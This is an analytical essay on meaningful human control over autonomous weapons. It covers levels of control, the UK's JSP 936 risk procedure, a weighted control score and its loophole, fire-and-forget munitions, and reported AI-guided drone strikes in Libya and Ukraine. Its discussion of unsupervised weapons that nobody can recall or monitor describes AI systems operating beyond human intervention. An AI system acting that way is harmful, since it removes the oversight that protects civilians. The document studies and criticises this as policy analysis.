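Noel Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal, would accept level 2 if people deliberate about the targets on the list, and rejects the other levels. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt and invent explanations, so an observer under pressure may mistake farm tools on a truck for rifles, or a man shooting at a wolf for an enemy fighter. Even at level 2, people are tempted to accept whichever target is ranked first.

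He argues against level 3 by citing an experiment by Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. This is a good reason to distrust approval under pressure, but it doesn't show that approval is always worthless. The West Point cadets, who had a guide to check the aircraft against, followed wrong advice fairly rarely.

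Amoroso and Tamburrini use almost the same scale but permit more of its levels. By default, every weapon must operate at level 1 or 2. States may agree internationally on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, as long as humans can still prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, be held criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and make the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

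They write each exception as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the mission is, where it happens and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the required level. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles, and operates where little unexpected can happen, then a human supervisor with a veto is enough. Their other suggestions are as follows:

- Approval at level 3 may be enough for a planned strike, because people have already chosen the target and only need to confirm that nothing has changed.
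- Approval may also be enough for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or some deserts, since the person approving can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering.
- Circling for long periods, learning and operating in swarms all make a weapon less predictable and call for level 1 or 2.
- Level 5 does not count as human control, unless the time and area are so narrow that a human has in effect chosen the target.

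Amoroso and Tamburrini's default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. They would forbid an unforeseen kind of weapon from operating with less human control than level 2 until states agreed otherwise. The ICRC proposal would ban weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable by design, and allow the rest under strict conditions, so it would usually permit the same weapon if it met those conditions.

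Their rule is safer, but it depends on agreements that states have found very hard to reach. Taken literally, it would stop navies from using automatic missile defences, which hardly anyone opposes, until a treaty listed them. A single country could apply the same rule to itself, though Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that senior American officials may override their own department's policy on autonomous weapons. Publishing the reasons for each exception would at least make it harder to grant exceptions for convenience.

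Levels 2 to 5 of the scale differ partly in who selects the target, but Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that there is no universally accepted account of what selection involves. A commander who sets a munition to attack any radar of a certain type has selected a category, while the munition selects the individual radar. *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) suggests instead setting general criteria that any control arrangement must meet, whatever the weapon. This would avoid arguments about labels, but an institution would still have to say how much time and information a person needs.

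### Restrictions that reduce the control needed

Restricting a weapon can take fewer resources than supervising it more closely. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* includes the limits on targets, time and area that Boulanin and colleagues describe, and treats the type of target as perhaps the most important factor. The ICRC's 2021 position would also limit the scale of use.

Restrictions also make the risk easier to assess. Testers can examine one runway but not every road in a province. A limit of one attack per flight caps the damage from a single flight even if nobody knows how likely a mistake is.

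However, a restriction does not adjust when circumstances change. A boundary around a military airfield keeps a drone away from the nearby town, but it does not protect a Red Cross convoy that drives through the gate. Someone has to see the convoy, or commanders need very good reasons to think that no convoy will come.

### Who assesses, and when

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires project teams to assess ethical risk at the outset and again whenever a material change in scope or outputs alters the overall risk. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, they must assess the impact of each. For a drone that can attack either with human approval or independently, they must therefore assess both modes.

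Teams rate each use by the likelihood and impact of its risks, and the rating determines who must approve it. The highest-rated risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The next-highest go to defence-wide bodies such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay with the part of the armed forces or ministry that runs the project. Uses that are novel, contentious or have kinetic effects get special attention.

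Each of these organisations must also have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure someone identifies and manages the risks of trading ethics against military effectiveness. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025), every major organisation in the ministry now has one.

After approval, staff must re-examine how people exercise control whenever the context of use changes. They must also keep managing risk throughout the system's life, because the system may adapt and hidden problems may emerge. If it causes severe harm or operates outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right people have reviewed it. In practice, someone should check whether the old assessment still holds after a software update, a change of crew, a new enemy tactic or a move from desert to city.

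One weakness of using the procedure to set control is that the rating determines how senior the person who signs must be, not how much control there is. For example, a rating that requires a minister's signature does not also give an analyst more time.

The rating also uses "residual risk", meaning the risk that remains if controls are in place "and working as intended". Using it means assuming that safeguards work, when the assessment should test whether they do. Suppose a team rates its targeting software as critical, then lists human review of every target as a safeguard and lowers the rating to moderate. The project no longer needs senior approval, so nobody senior checks whether reviewers have thirty minutes or twenty seconds for each target. A better rule would credit human review only with the share of errors that reviewers caught in realistic trials.

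Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ministry has dealt with this. *Supporting Resources*, a page written for British defence project teams, notes that the public cannot see the second part of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit. The ministry also said the directive was in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development.

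### When control conflicts with other principles

Measures that increase human control sometimes make a military system less secure. A radio link lets an operator stop a drone, but the enemy can jam, hack or trace the link. Detailed logs help investigators find out who made a mistake, but a captured log may reveal how a unit chooses its targets.

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that principles alone cannot settle such conflicts. Someone has to balance the principles in each case, and guidance that leaves this entirely to developers and operators relies on people who may know little about ethics. Blanchard and colleagues find similar trade-offs in how institutions divide a system's life cycle into stages, whom they consult, what they want accountability to achieve, how they audit, and how they make systems transparent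 and traceable.

The level of control depends directly on whom an institution consults. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues want a forum with many kinds of participant to decide how much risk is tolerable, based partly on a community's "risk appetite". They concede that it is difficult to say who the community is for an international weapon rule. An army may be willing to run a risk that falls mainly on villagers in another country, who are unlikely to be included in the forum.

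Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo also warn that compliance is likely to become superficial if it is measured only with numbers. An armed force could report that humans approved every target without reporting how long they spent. Their argument for case-by-case balancing is persuasive only above the minimum level of control, because that minimum would not constrain an institution that could waive it whenever a mission seemed valuable enough.

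### A ship under missile attack

Automatic missile defence is the best case for a low level of control. A missile that travels 300 metres a second and appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If four arrive together, an officer who has to approve each shot in turn has about 12 seconds for each.

A mistaken shot from a warship's missile-defence gun could bring down an aircraft, but failing to stop a missile could kill much of the crew. Either error would be severe and irreversible. The target is fairly predictable, because few things fly at a missile's speed straight towards a warship. The gun's range is short, and the crew can leave it off until there is a threat. An enemy may send decoys, but firing at them wastes ammunition without harming civilians.

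The captain can reduce the risk further by restricting the gun to fast objects heading for the ship. That leaves level 4, supervision with a veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this level for such systems. The US directive they discuss also permits it for defending crewed bases and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as the weapon doesn't select humans as targets.

Noel Sharkey's guidelines rule out letting a ship's gun fire at incoming missiles without human approval. One of his examples is the Patriot, another missile defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft. It shows that a weapon "only attacks objects" if it can tell a missile from an aircraft with people inside. Ships may still need automatic defences, since a crew that stopped to deliberate might not survive. The exception for these weapons should therefore depend on the airspace. Near a busy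 airport, the same gun might need human approval for each shot, or the crew might have to keep it off.

Whether the ship meets the 2021 floor depends on what the supervisor can still prevent. Nobody can reliably veto a particular shot within a second or two, but a supervisor who watches the wider airspace can switch the gun off several minutes before an airliner comes within range. The crew therefore has timely control over the danger to airliners.

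### A search for vehicles near a town

A commander might want three armed drones to search 50 square kilometres of farmland beside a town for two hours and attack any military trucks they find. The trucks have people in them, and similar trucks carry farm workers. The commander doesn't know which vehicles the drones will find, traffic changes by the minute, and an enemy who learns how the software identifies targets can move supplies in civilian lorries. All three drones run the same software, so one error in how it identifies military trucks could lead to three mistaken attacks.

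Every factor supports tight control, and none of Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions applies. The drones may search and report, but a person viewing live images must choose each target. If the link fails, the drones should stop attacking, because otherwise they would be searching for people to kill without human supervision.

The higher level of control also has much smaller drawbacks here than it would on the ship. If the drones found ten trucks in two hours, one operator would have an average of 12 minutes for each. A delay might let a truck escape, which is a real loss, but the commander can look for it again the next day.

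Restrictions on the drones could justify a lower level of human control. If they could attack only tanks, for ten minutes, on a single road that the commander's own troops had closed, approval of each target might be enough. If the search were widened to all vehicles, the stricter requirement would apply again.

Armed forces have made similar adjustments. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an early version of the British Brimstone missile whose only mode was to search for targets by itself within an area its operator had designated. This mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

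### Scoring control as a weighted sum

Working through seven factors takes judgement, and officials may prefer a number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for cyber weapons. They score a system from 0 to 1 on how well its users understand it, how well they can predict it, whether they can override it, how much time they have to intervene, and whether others can audit it afterwards. The total is a weighted sum:

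Score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Override has the largest weight, 0.30 out of a total of 1. A weapon that nobody can stop can therefore still score 0.70 if it gets full marks for everything else.

Whether 0.70 is enough depends on the target, because Nayak and colleagues raise the pass mark as the weapon's targets become more likely to be civilian. If *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, the pass mark is 0.70 × *p* + 0.28. The 0.28 comes from their assumption that military advantage must be at least fifteen times the harm. The last column below, calculated from their formula, gives the lowest override score that could pass with full marks on everything else.

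| Probability that the target is civilian | Pass mark | Lowest override score that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.805 | 0.35 |
| 85% | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.93 |

In the top row, a weapon with no override passes even though one of its targets is more likely than not to be civilian. A measure of meaningful human control should not pass such a weapon.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem in a footnote. They calculate that a system with an override score of only 0.60 can reach a total of 0.88 and pass a mark of 0.875. They conclude that assessors must also check each component separately, and on their figures the override score would have to be at least 0.93. With these minimums, the problem arises only if someone uses the total alone. Their proposed treaty text would allow this, because a state can defend itself against responsibility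 partly by showing that the total exceeded the pass mark, and the text does not mention the separate check.

Giving override a larger weight would narrow the loophole but not remove its cause, which is that the formula adds up scores for factors that only work together. A cyber weapon gets full marks for time if its users have hours between seeing an action and the action becoming irreversible, even though they can't use that time to stop it without an override.

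### Why a floor is needed as well

A floor is a test that comes before the score. If nobody understands the system and can stop it in time, the use fails whatever the total. The score can then help to compare systems that pass. The argument for keeping the two apart is this:

1. A score depends on estimates of how well people understand and can predict a system.
2. Some of these estimates will be wrong, and often nobody will find out until the system does something unexpected.
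3. High marks for understanding and prediction are no help at that point, because they were the mistake.
4. What limits the harm is somebody's ability to notice and intervene.
5. High marks elsewhere therefore cannot make up for the lack of this ability.

The estimates in the cyber proposal were fragile. Nayak and colleagues gave an imaginary well-governed defensive system a score of 0.91, above the 0.875 needed to pass. When three copies of a language model scored it independently, it got between 0.80 and 0.82 and failed. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are illustrative and that no panel of experts has set them.

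The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because a built-in limit can also contain unexpected harm. The step is therefore weaker for a brief flight over empty sea than for a system that runs for hours, covers a wide area or spreads from one network to another.

Critics can also object that a minimum level of human control will sometimes rule out the safer option. A drone without a radio link might cause less harm on average than one that the enemy can hack and redirect. If an armed force had good evidence for this, insisting on a link would be hard to defend on grounds of harm alone. But the comparison depends on how often hackers would succeed and how often the unsupervised drone would err, and estimates of both are among the least certain in the assessment. An institution that wants the unsupervised drone also has an interest in estimates that favour it.

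### When nobody knows the probabilities

A procedure based on risk is hardest to apply when nobody can estimate a system's risks. For example, an army might want to use truck-recognition software in a country where no one has tested it. The software might be wrong once in a thousand times or once in five.

Tests help only if they resemble real use. If the software makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, its users can be 95 per cent confident that it errs less than about once in 100 uses. The same result is poor evidence of how the software will perform in a country with different trucks, roads and weather, and it soon goes out of date if the software keeps learning.

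Assessors should not rely on a probability just because it is plausible. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues want them to judge the strength of the knowledge behind each one. If two systems both have an estimated error rate of 2 per cent, but one estimate is based on thousands of trials and the other on an engineer's guess, the systems should not get the same level of control. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also warns that some risks of AI in aircraft may be hard to quantify, and advises developers to include this uncertainty in the system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe.

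Without the missing number, the army can still have a person identify every truck from independent images, so that civilians' safety depends much less on the software. It can also limit the worst outcome by restricting the drone to one attack on a closed road. JSP 936 requires staff to constrain a system's behaviour because constraints make its risks easier to quantify. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that unpredictability does not necessarily rule out a weapon under restricted conditions, but that weapons with humans out of the loop should be prohibited.

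Relying on human checks replaces one unknown with another, because the army may not know how many errors its operators catch. But it can measure that before the war with its own staff and equipment, which is much easier than predicting every truck in a foreign country. If the army can neither check the targets nor cap the damage, it has no basis for saying that a low level of control is enough.

### Why a missing assessment makes use unwarranted

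Under the 2021 principle, an institution can do wrong by using a system without producing an assessment, even if the system is in fact safe, because the principle is about whether people have a justification for using it. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies has acted wrongly even if the patient turns out to be fine, because the doctor had no grounds for thinking the drug was safe for that patient.

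An assessment is useful even when a lucky guess would have set the right level of control, because the supervisor learns from it which failures to look for. A supervisor who does not know what failure looks like will probably shut the system down too late, even with an excellent off switch. Staff can also compare the assessment with what the system actually does to tell when conditions have changed.

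A bad risk assessment differs from a missing one because people can challenge it. If a team wrongly assumes that no civilians use a road, someone who knows the area can read the assessment and object. This holds only if the team made a real attempt to assess the risk. A form filled in just to get a signature is no better than a blank one. If a careful assessment turns out to be wrong because of something nobody could have known, the use was still warranted when people decided on it.

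The law already requires much of this assessment for systems that could hurt civilians. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, points out that humanitarian and human rights law clearly require people to assess the effects of technology that may cause the kinds of harm the law seeks to prevent. The British principles go further and cover effects on everyone who uses a system or is affected by it, including the ministry's staff.

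### Is this too cautious?

Commanders can reasonably reply that war is full of unknown probabilities and that refusing to use a system has risks too, so a rule based only on the risks of using it is biased towards doing nothing. If an army spends six months testing a new air-defence system before using it, missiles that the system might have stopped will land on people.

This objection does not defeat the 2021 principle, because the principle requires neither certainty nor a complete set of numbers. An assessment can be short when time is short, and it should count the harm that the system would prevent. Suppose the air-defence system arrives in a city under attack tonight. In an hour, its crew could establish that it may mistake airliners for missiles, ask the authorities to close the airspace, post someone who can shut the system down, and agree to review the arrangement in the morning.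 That assessment is thin, but it deals with the most obvious way the system could kill hundreds of people by mistake.

The charge of excessive caution is fairer if the principle is read strictly, to mean that nobody may use a system whose risks they cannot assess, however closely they supervise it. This could stop a bomb-disposal team from using an experimental camera system on a robot in a building full of unknown dangers, even if a soldier steers the robot throughout. The soldier can ignore the software, and the robot is there to keep people away from the bomb. It makes more sense to require a risk assessment before people relax control, and to let those who cannot yet provide one use the system under close control.

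Even on this reading, caution puts an armed force at some disadvantage, because an enemy who skips the assessment can use a new system sooner and with fewer people, and will sometimes gain from it. The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on preparation, since most of the work in the six steps can be done in peacetime, when an extra month of testing costs money but doesn't lead to deaths.

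## Why fire-and-forget uses may be ruled out

A risk assessment describes conditions at the time people made it, whether months before a war or ten minutes before an attack. If conditions change, someone has to notice and act. Nobody can do that with a fire-and-forget system, which is the best reason for the 2021 principle to rule such uses out. But "fire and forget" can mean at least three different things, and the argument is much stronger against some than others.

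### Three meanings of the phrase

Armed forces first used the phrase for missiles that steer themselves after launch, so that the crew can turn away or attack something else. It now covers:

- **Homing missiles.** A person chooses the target, and the missile guides itself there.
- **Searching munitions.** A person chooses an area and a kind of target, and after launch the munition finds the particular thing to strike.
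- **Unwatched systems.** People switch on any kind of AI and leave it running, with nobody monitoring it or able to stop it. It need not be a weapon. A program that blocks suspicious network traffic all weekend while the office is empty would qualify.

A pilot who fires a homing missile at a tank knows which tank it will hit, if it works, and roughly when, but a commander who launches a searching munition doesn't know which target it will hit or when. If software runs unwatched, the commander may not even know how many actions it will take. Unlike a missile, which can make only one mistake, a program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

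### Which of these the 2021 principle excludes

Taddeo and colleagues do not define "fire and forget", but their principle clearly excludes unwatched systems. The minimum level of control requires a person who can "unplug" the system in time, and their separate principle of reliability requires monitoring for as long as the system is in use. They accept that monitoring has to be feasible with the time and computing power available, so an institution could presumably check only a sample of a program's decisions, but it would have to check some.

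Their position on searching munitions is less clear. The principle as stated does not cover weapons, but its requirements still apply to kinetic uses. A searching munition without a communication link cannot meet those requirements because nobody can shut it down after launch.

The same reasoning would seem to rule out most homing missiles, which nobody can switch off in flight either. Yet air forces have fired them for decades, and neither Sparrow nor Horowitz and Scharre think that they create a new ethical problem. Taddeo and colleagues define AI as "interactive, autonomous, and self-learning agency", so their principle would not cover a missile that steers towards a hot engine without learning anything. This exemption is becoming less useful as manufacturers replace simple heat seekers with neural networks that recognise targets in a video image. Such a network has usually finished learning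 before launch, and the definition does not settle whether it is still "self-learning".

The word "timely" is also ambiguous. Suppose an operator flies a drone for twenty minutes with live video, then lets it steer itself for the last twenty seconds. On a strict reading, the operator must be able to stop the drone until it hits, while on a looser reading, this is required only as long as anything important could still change. The article leaves both readings open, but the reasons for the principle give some guidance.

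### How an assessment expires

The case against fire-and-forget use can be set out in steps.

1. Nobody can fully predict what an AI system will do in conditions that its testers did not try.
2. Conditions also change after launch, for example because civilians arrive, soldiers surrender or a ceasefire begins.
3. If nobody can observe the system and its surroundings, nobody will notice an error or a change. If nobody can intervene, noticing would not help.
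4. The assessment made at launch is then the only protection against unintended harm.
5. That assessment becomes less reliable the longer the system runs.
6. At some point it no longer justifies the use, even if it did at launch.

A simple formula shows how much the running time matters. Call a change "decisive" if it would have led the commander to cancel the attack. If decisive changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that none has happened after *t* hours is e^(−λt). The chance that at least one has happened is therefore:

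P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If a decisive change is expected once every ten hours, λ is 0.1 per hour, and the chance of such a change is about 0.08 per cent during a 30-second flight and 45 per cent during six hours of loitering. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative, because nobody has measured λ for a real battlefield.

| Surroundings | Decisive change expected | 30 seconds | 2 hours | 6 hours |
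|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sea | once in 1,000 hours | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Desert | once in 10 hours | 0.08% | 18% | 45% |
| Busy town | once in half an hour | 1.7% | 98% | over 99.9% |

On these figures, half a minute over the town is riskier than six hours over the sea. A commander could also use an acceptable level of risk to set a time limit. If that level is a 1 per cent chance that the assessment has expired, the munition can fly unsupervised for about ten hours over the sea, six minutes over the desert, or 18 seconds over the town.

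A communication link changes the result because *t* is then the time since someone last looked and could still act. If an operator checks the desert every minute, the chance of a decisive change since the last check is at most 0.17 per cent, even in the sixth hour. The argument therefore has little force against long flights unless they involve long gaps in supervision.

P is the chance that the assessment is out of date, which is higher than the chance that someone dies as a result, because the munition may never find a target. The formula also assumes a steady rate, but refugees tend to move in groups, and the attack itself may cause them to move. The formula leaves out the system's own errors as well. If software mistakes one civilian lorry in fifty for a military truck, a short flight doesn't prevent that. For brief attacks, the risk of such errors will often be larger than the risk of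 an outdated assessment, so an institution has to justify these attacks mainly by testing the software and checking the target, and can worry less about the time elapsed since the assessment.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of a searching munition in combat comes from Libya, and the evidence for it is weak. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces loyal to the Tripoli government had used drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" in 2020 to pursue retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said their users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

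Many newspapers concluded that a robot had hunted down people on its own for the first time. Rešlová's teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, includes the panel's key paragraphs and an article from The Verge that gives several reasons for doubt. The panel did not state that an unsupervised Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The "or" in its wording leaves open which weapon hit whom, and the same offensive involved howitzers and rockets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought it sensible to say that people could use the Kargu-2 autonomously, but that nobody necessarily knew whether they had. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn read the report as heavily implying that they had. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

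The panel's sentence about data connections is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a drone doesn't need a connection to finish an attack on a target its operator has already chosen. Only the word "find" implies that the drone searched for targets itself, and that word is the panel's own description of what the weapon could in effect do.

Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or a program is choosing its targets, and the point applies well beyond Libya. Investigators who find the wreckage need the software settings or flight records to tell how the weapon was used, and a weapon with no data link may not leave any records.

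### Anti-radar munitions and landmines

Searching munitions are older than the current debate. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. It searches for radar signals and dives on their source. Radar crews often switch off their equipment to avoid giving away their position, so the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours while it waits for a signal.

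This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on the expiry argument. At the desert rate in the table, the chance of a decisive change within nine hours is 59 per cent. A six-minute limit would solve this but make the weapon mostly pointless, since a radar crew could stay silent for that long.

The Harpy's defenders can reply that its target profile makes mistakes unlikely. As Kallenborn put it, a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in their backpack, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The signal is also current, so the munition will not attack a site whose crew has packed up and left. But the signal shows only that a radar of the right type is transmitting, not who is standing next to it or whether a ceasefire began an hour ago. The families beside the radar truck in the earlier example would be in just as much danger from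 a Harpy.

Landmines are the extreme case of a weapon that people leave behind. A mine laid on a front line may still be live when the land has become a pasture. If such a change comes once in five years on average, the chance that it has happened within twenty years is 98 per cent. This problem arises even without AI. A mine's trigger is much cruder than the Harpy's, but the delay between laying and detonation would be dangerous even with a better one, because no trigger can check whether the reason for laying the mine still holds.

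Governments disagree about whether mines belong in the debate on autonomous weapons. At a UN consultation in May 2025, the United States wanted to leave out contact mines, arguing that they explode when touched without identifying anything and that specific rules already cover them. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that South Korea made similar remarks. Leaving mines out is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate treaties. They are still relevant as a precedent, because the objection to them has always been about what happens after the soldiers who laid them have gone.

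The landmine precedent can support either a ban on all searching munitions or just a time limit on them. Most states gave up anti-personnel mines entirely, but a 1996 protocol to the UN's convention on conventional weapons allows armed forces to scatter some mines from a distance, provided that the mines destroy or deactivate themselves within set periods. A munition that circles for an hour and then destroys itself is clearly closer to the mines that the protocol allows.

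### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones works like the guidance in a homing missile. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone descends, so pilots now hand the last part of the flight over to software. *Ukranian Drones*, an account of the war, describes a pilot called Lipa who used a drone named Bumblebee to attack a building that human-piloted drones had missed. Lipa flipped a switch to release the drone from human control. It lost its connection on the way down but kept going and hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether the strike had harmed any Russian soldiers.

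In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), another pilot said that without such software his team could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away. According to the website Trench Art, AI guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and spread to medium-range ones in 2026. Valle (2026) reported in June, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that pilots still fly the drones to the target area, and doubted that armed forces would want full autonomy even where it was technically possible.

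If the software takes control one kilometre from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone is on its own for 36 seconds. At the desert rate, the chance of a decisive change in that time is 0.1 per cent. A strict reading of the 2021 minimum would still exclude this use, but the expiry argument gives almost no reason to exclude it.

The argument depends on a person having properly chosen the target, and that is becoming harder to establish. Martyshchenko and Kuzakov's *Found, hit, without an operator*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, quotes someone who praises the software because it can detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see at all. If the software draws a box on the screen around something the pilot cannot make out, and the pilot accepts it, the pilot has not chosen a target in the way Lipa did. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone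 partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that it is very difficult to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike with the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses on Russian convoys, and the manufacturer would not comment.

### "Terminator mode"

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test of drones that searched for people to kill. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communication links near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, looked for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy called this setting "Terminator mode" and said "Everything it sees will be killed", as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. His company has not repeated the trial.

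The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also said there was no connection to the drones and no video, which makes it hard for anyone else to check whom they killed, or whether any of those people were trying to surrender. Small Wars Journal points out that this lack of logs and footage makes violations of the law harder to prove and easier to deny. It also means the people who launched the drones could learn little from the result, so their assessment before a second launch would be hardly better than before the first.

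Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of humans in the last stage of an attack, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax the rules. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since said that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

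### The Zaporizhzhia gas station

The most detailed evidence concerns a Russian drone strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was near, it was supposed to pick its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall instead, and the explosion killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men.

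The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft that normally needs a pilot and a radio link. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna on this version, only a camera and a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and code that, they said, showed what it had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

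Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters examined two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model of computer from their photographs, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have intervened, but not that the drone chose its own target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The investigators rely on the code for the claim that it chose its own target. Overall, the evidence is considerably stronger than anything from Libya.

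The drone falls between a homing missile and a searching munition, since people chose the gas station and let the software choose what to hit there. The standard Molniya has a range of up to 40 kilometres, which would take 24 minutes to fly at 100 kilometres an hour. At the table's rate for a busy town, the chance of a decisive change before it arrived would be 55 per cent.

But this assumes the commander would have cancelled the attack because there were people at the gas station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was deliberately aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. A video link would have let an operator see the student, but it would have saved her only if the operator had been willing to call off the drone. The attack would have been wrong even with perfect human control, and under the 2021 principle the launch was also unwarranted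 because nobody had kept the ability to stop it.

The Molniya's missing antenna was a design choice, whereas Lipa's drone lost a link that its pilot had been using. The military reasons for leaving out the antenna are strong. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the defenders cannot jam this version and have to shoot it down. Pilots have also become prime targets in Ukraine, and a drone that needs no pilot puts none at risk. Alexander Blanchard, who co-wrote the 2021 principle, lists similar attractions in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, including the ability to operate where users would lose the signal and to make up for a shortage of soldiers at the front. An armed force that accepts the principle gives up these advantages, which its enemy may keep.

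### Whether limits set before launch are enough

Many governments think people can keep enough control over a weapon without being able to call it back. The chair of the May 2025 consultation asked whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said it does not. Germany expected people to exercise most control before that stage. Russia's list of ways to control a weapon indirectly included limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It wanted each state to choose its own methods.

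David Omand, a former British intelligence chief, develops this argument further in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from a talk in June 2026. He imagines a British or French warship in the Strait of Hormuz with only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. No human can judge each attack in that time, so he argues that commanders should decide in advance how much weight the machine gives to military effect, civilian harm and its own uncertainty, and should answer for the weights they set. Omand argues that a machine can log these weights for others to inspect, while nobody can inspect a decision that a frightened officer makes in three seconds.

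This is a good argument about ships under attack, where the crew is present and the danger is over quickly, but it applies poorly to a munition that has been circling for hours. In that case, nobody can intervene because the link is missing, even though there is plenty of time for a person to look at the scene. Omand also expects the human supervisor to keep monitoring the system and to step in if circumstances change, so even this proposal does not defend fire-and-forget use. A log is useful only if it survives, and if a munition has no link and destroys itself on impact, its log will usually be destroyed too.

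Limits set in advance work only for changes that people can foresee and describe. Suppose a navy launches a munition to patrol empty sea for six hours and attack any warship of a certain class, and the two sides agree to a ceasefire after two hours. The munition can stay inside its boundary, with no civilians nearby, and still restart the war by sinking a ship of the right class. A self-destruct timer would stop it four hours too late, whereas a recall command could stop it as soon as the news arrived.

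A more sophisticated weapon might detect some changes itself. If it can recognise civilians and hold fire, it carries out part of a new assessment just before it strikes. Kramer mentions experts who think the law should one day require AI in weapons for this reason, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. A homing missile that turns away from a crowd is plainly better than one that doesn't, but the same software both selects the target and checks the selection. If it has misclassified a bus as a troop carrier, it will probably repeat the error when it checks. The weapon also cannot detect a ceasefire from the air.

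Critics of the governments' position at the consultation focused on timing. Human Rights Watch argued that limits are less useful the further in advance people set them, and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack. It also said that a kill switch is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it. Mexico wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground has changed. Even France, which did not think direct control was always necessary, said that operators must be able to monitor a system's reliability while it is deployed, and that some situations call for the ability to deactivate it where feasible. France's position is close to the minimum that Taddeo and colleagues set.

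The governments were also answering a legal question, and their answer could be right without refuting the 2021 principle. Taddeo and colleagues offer their principles as guidance on what to do beyond existing law, so an attack can be lawful and still be unwarranted on their account.

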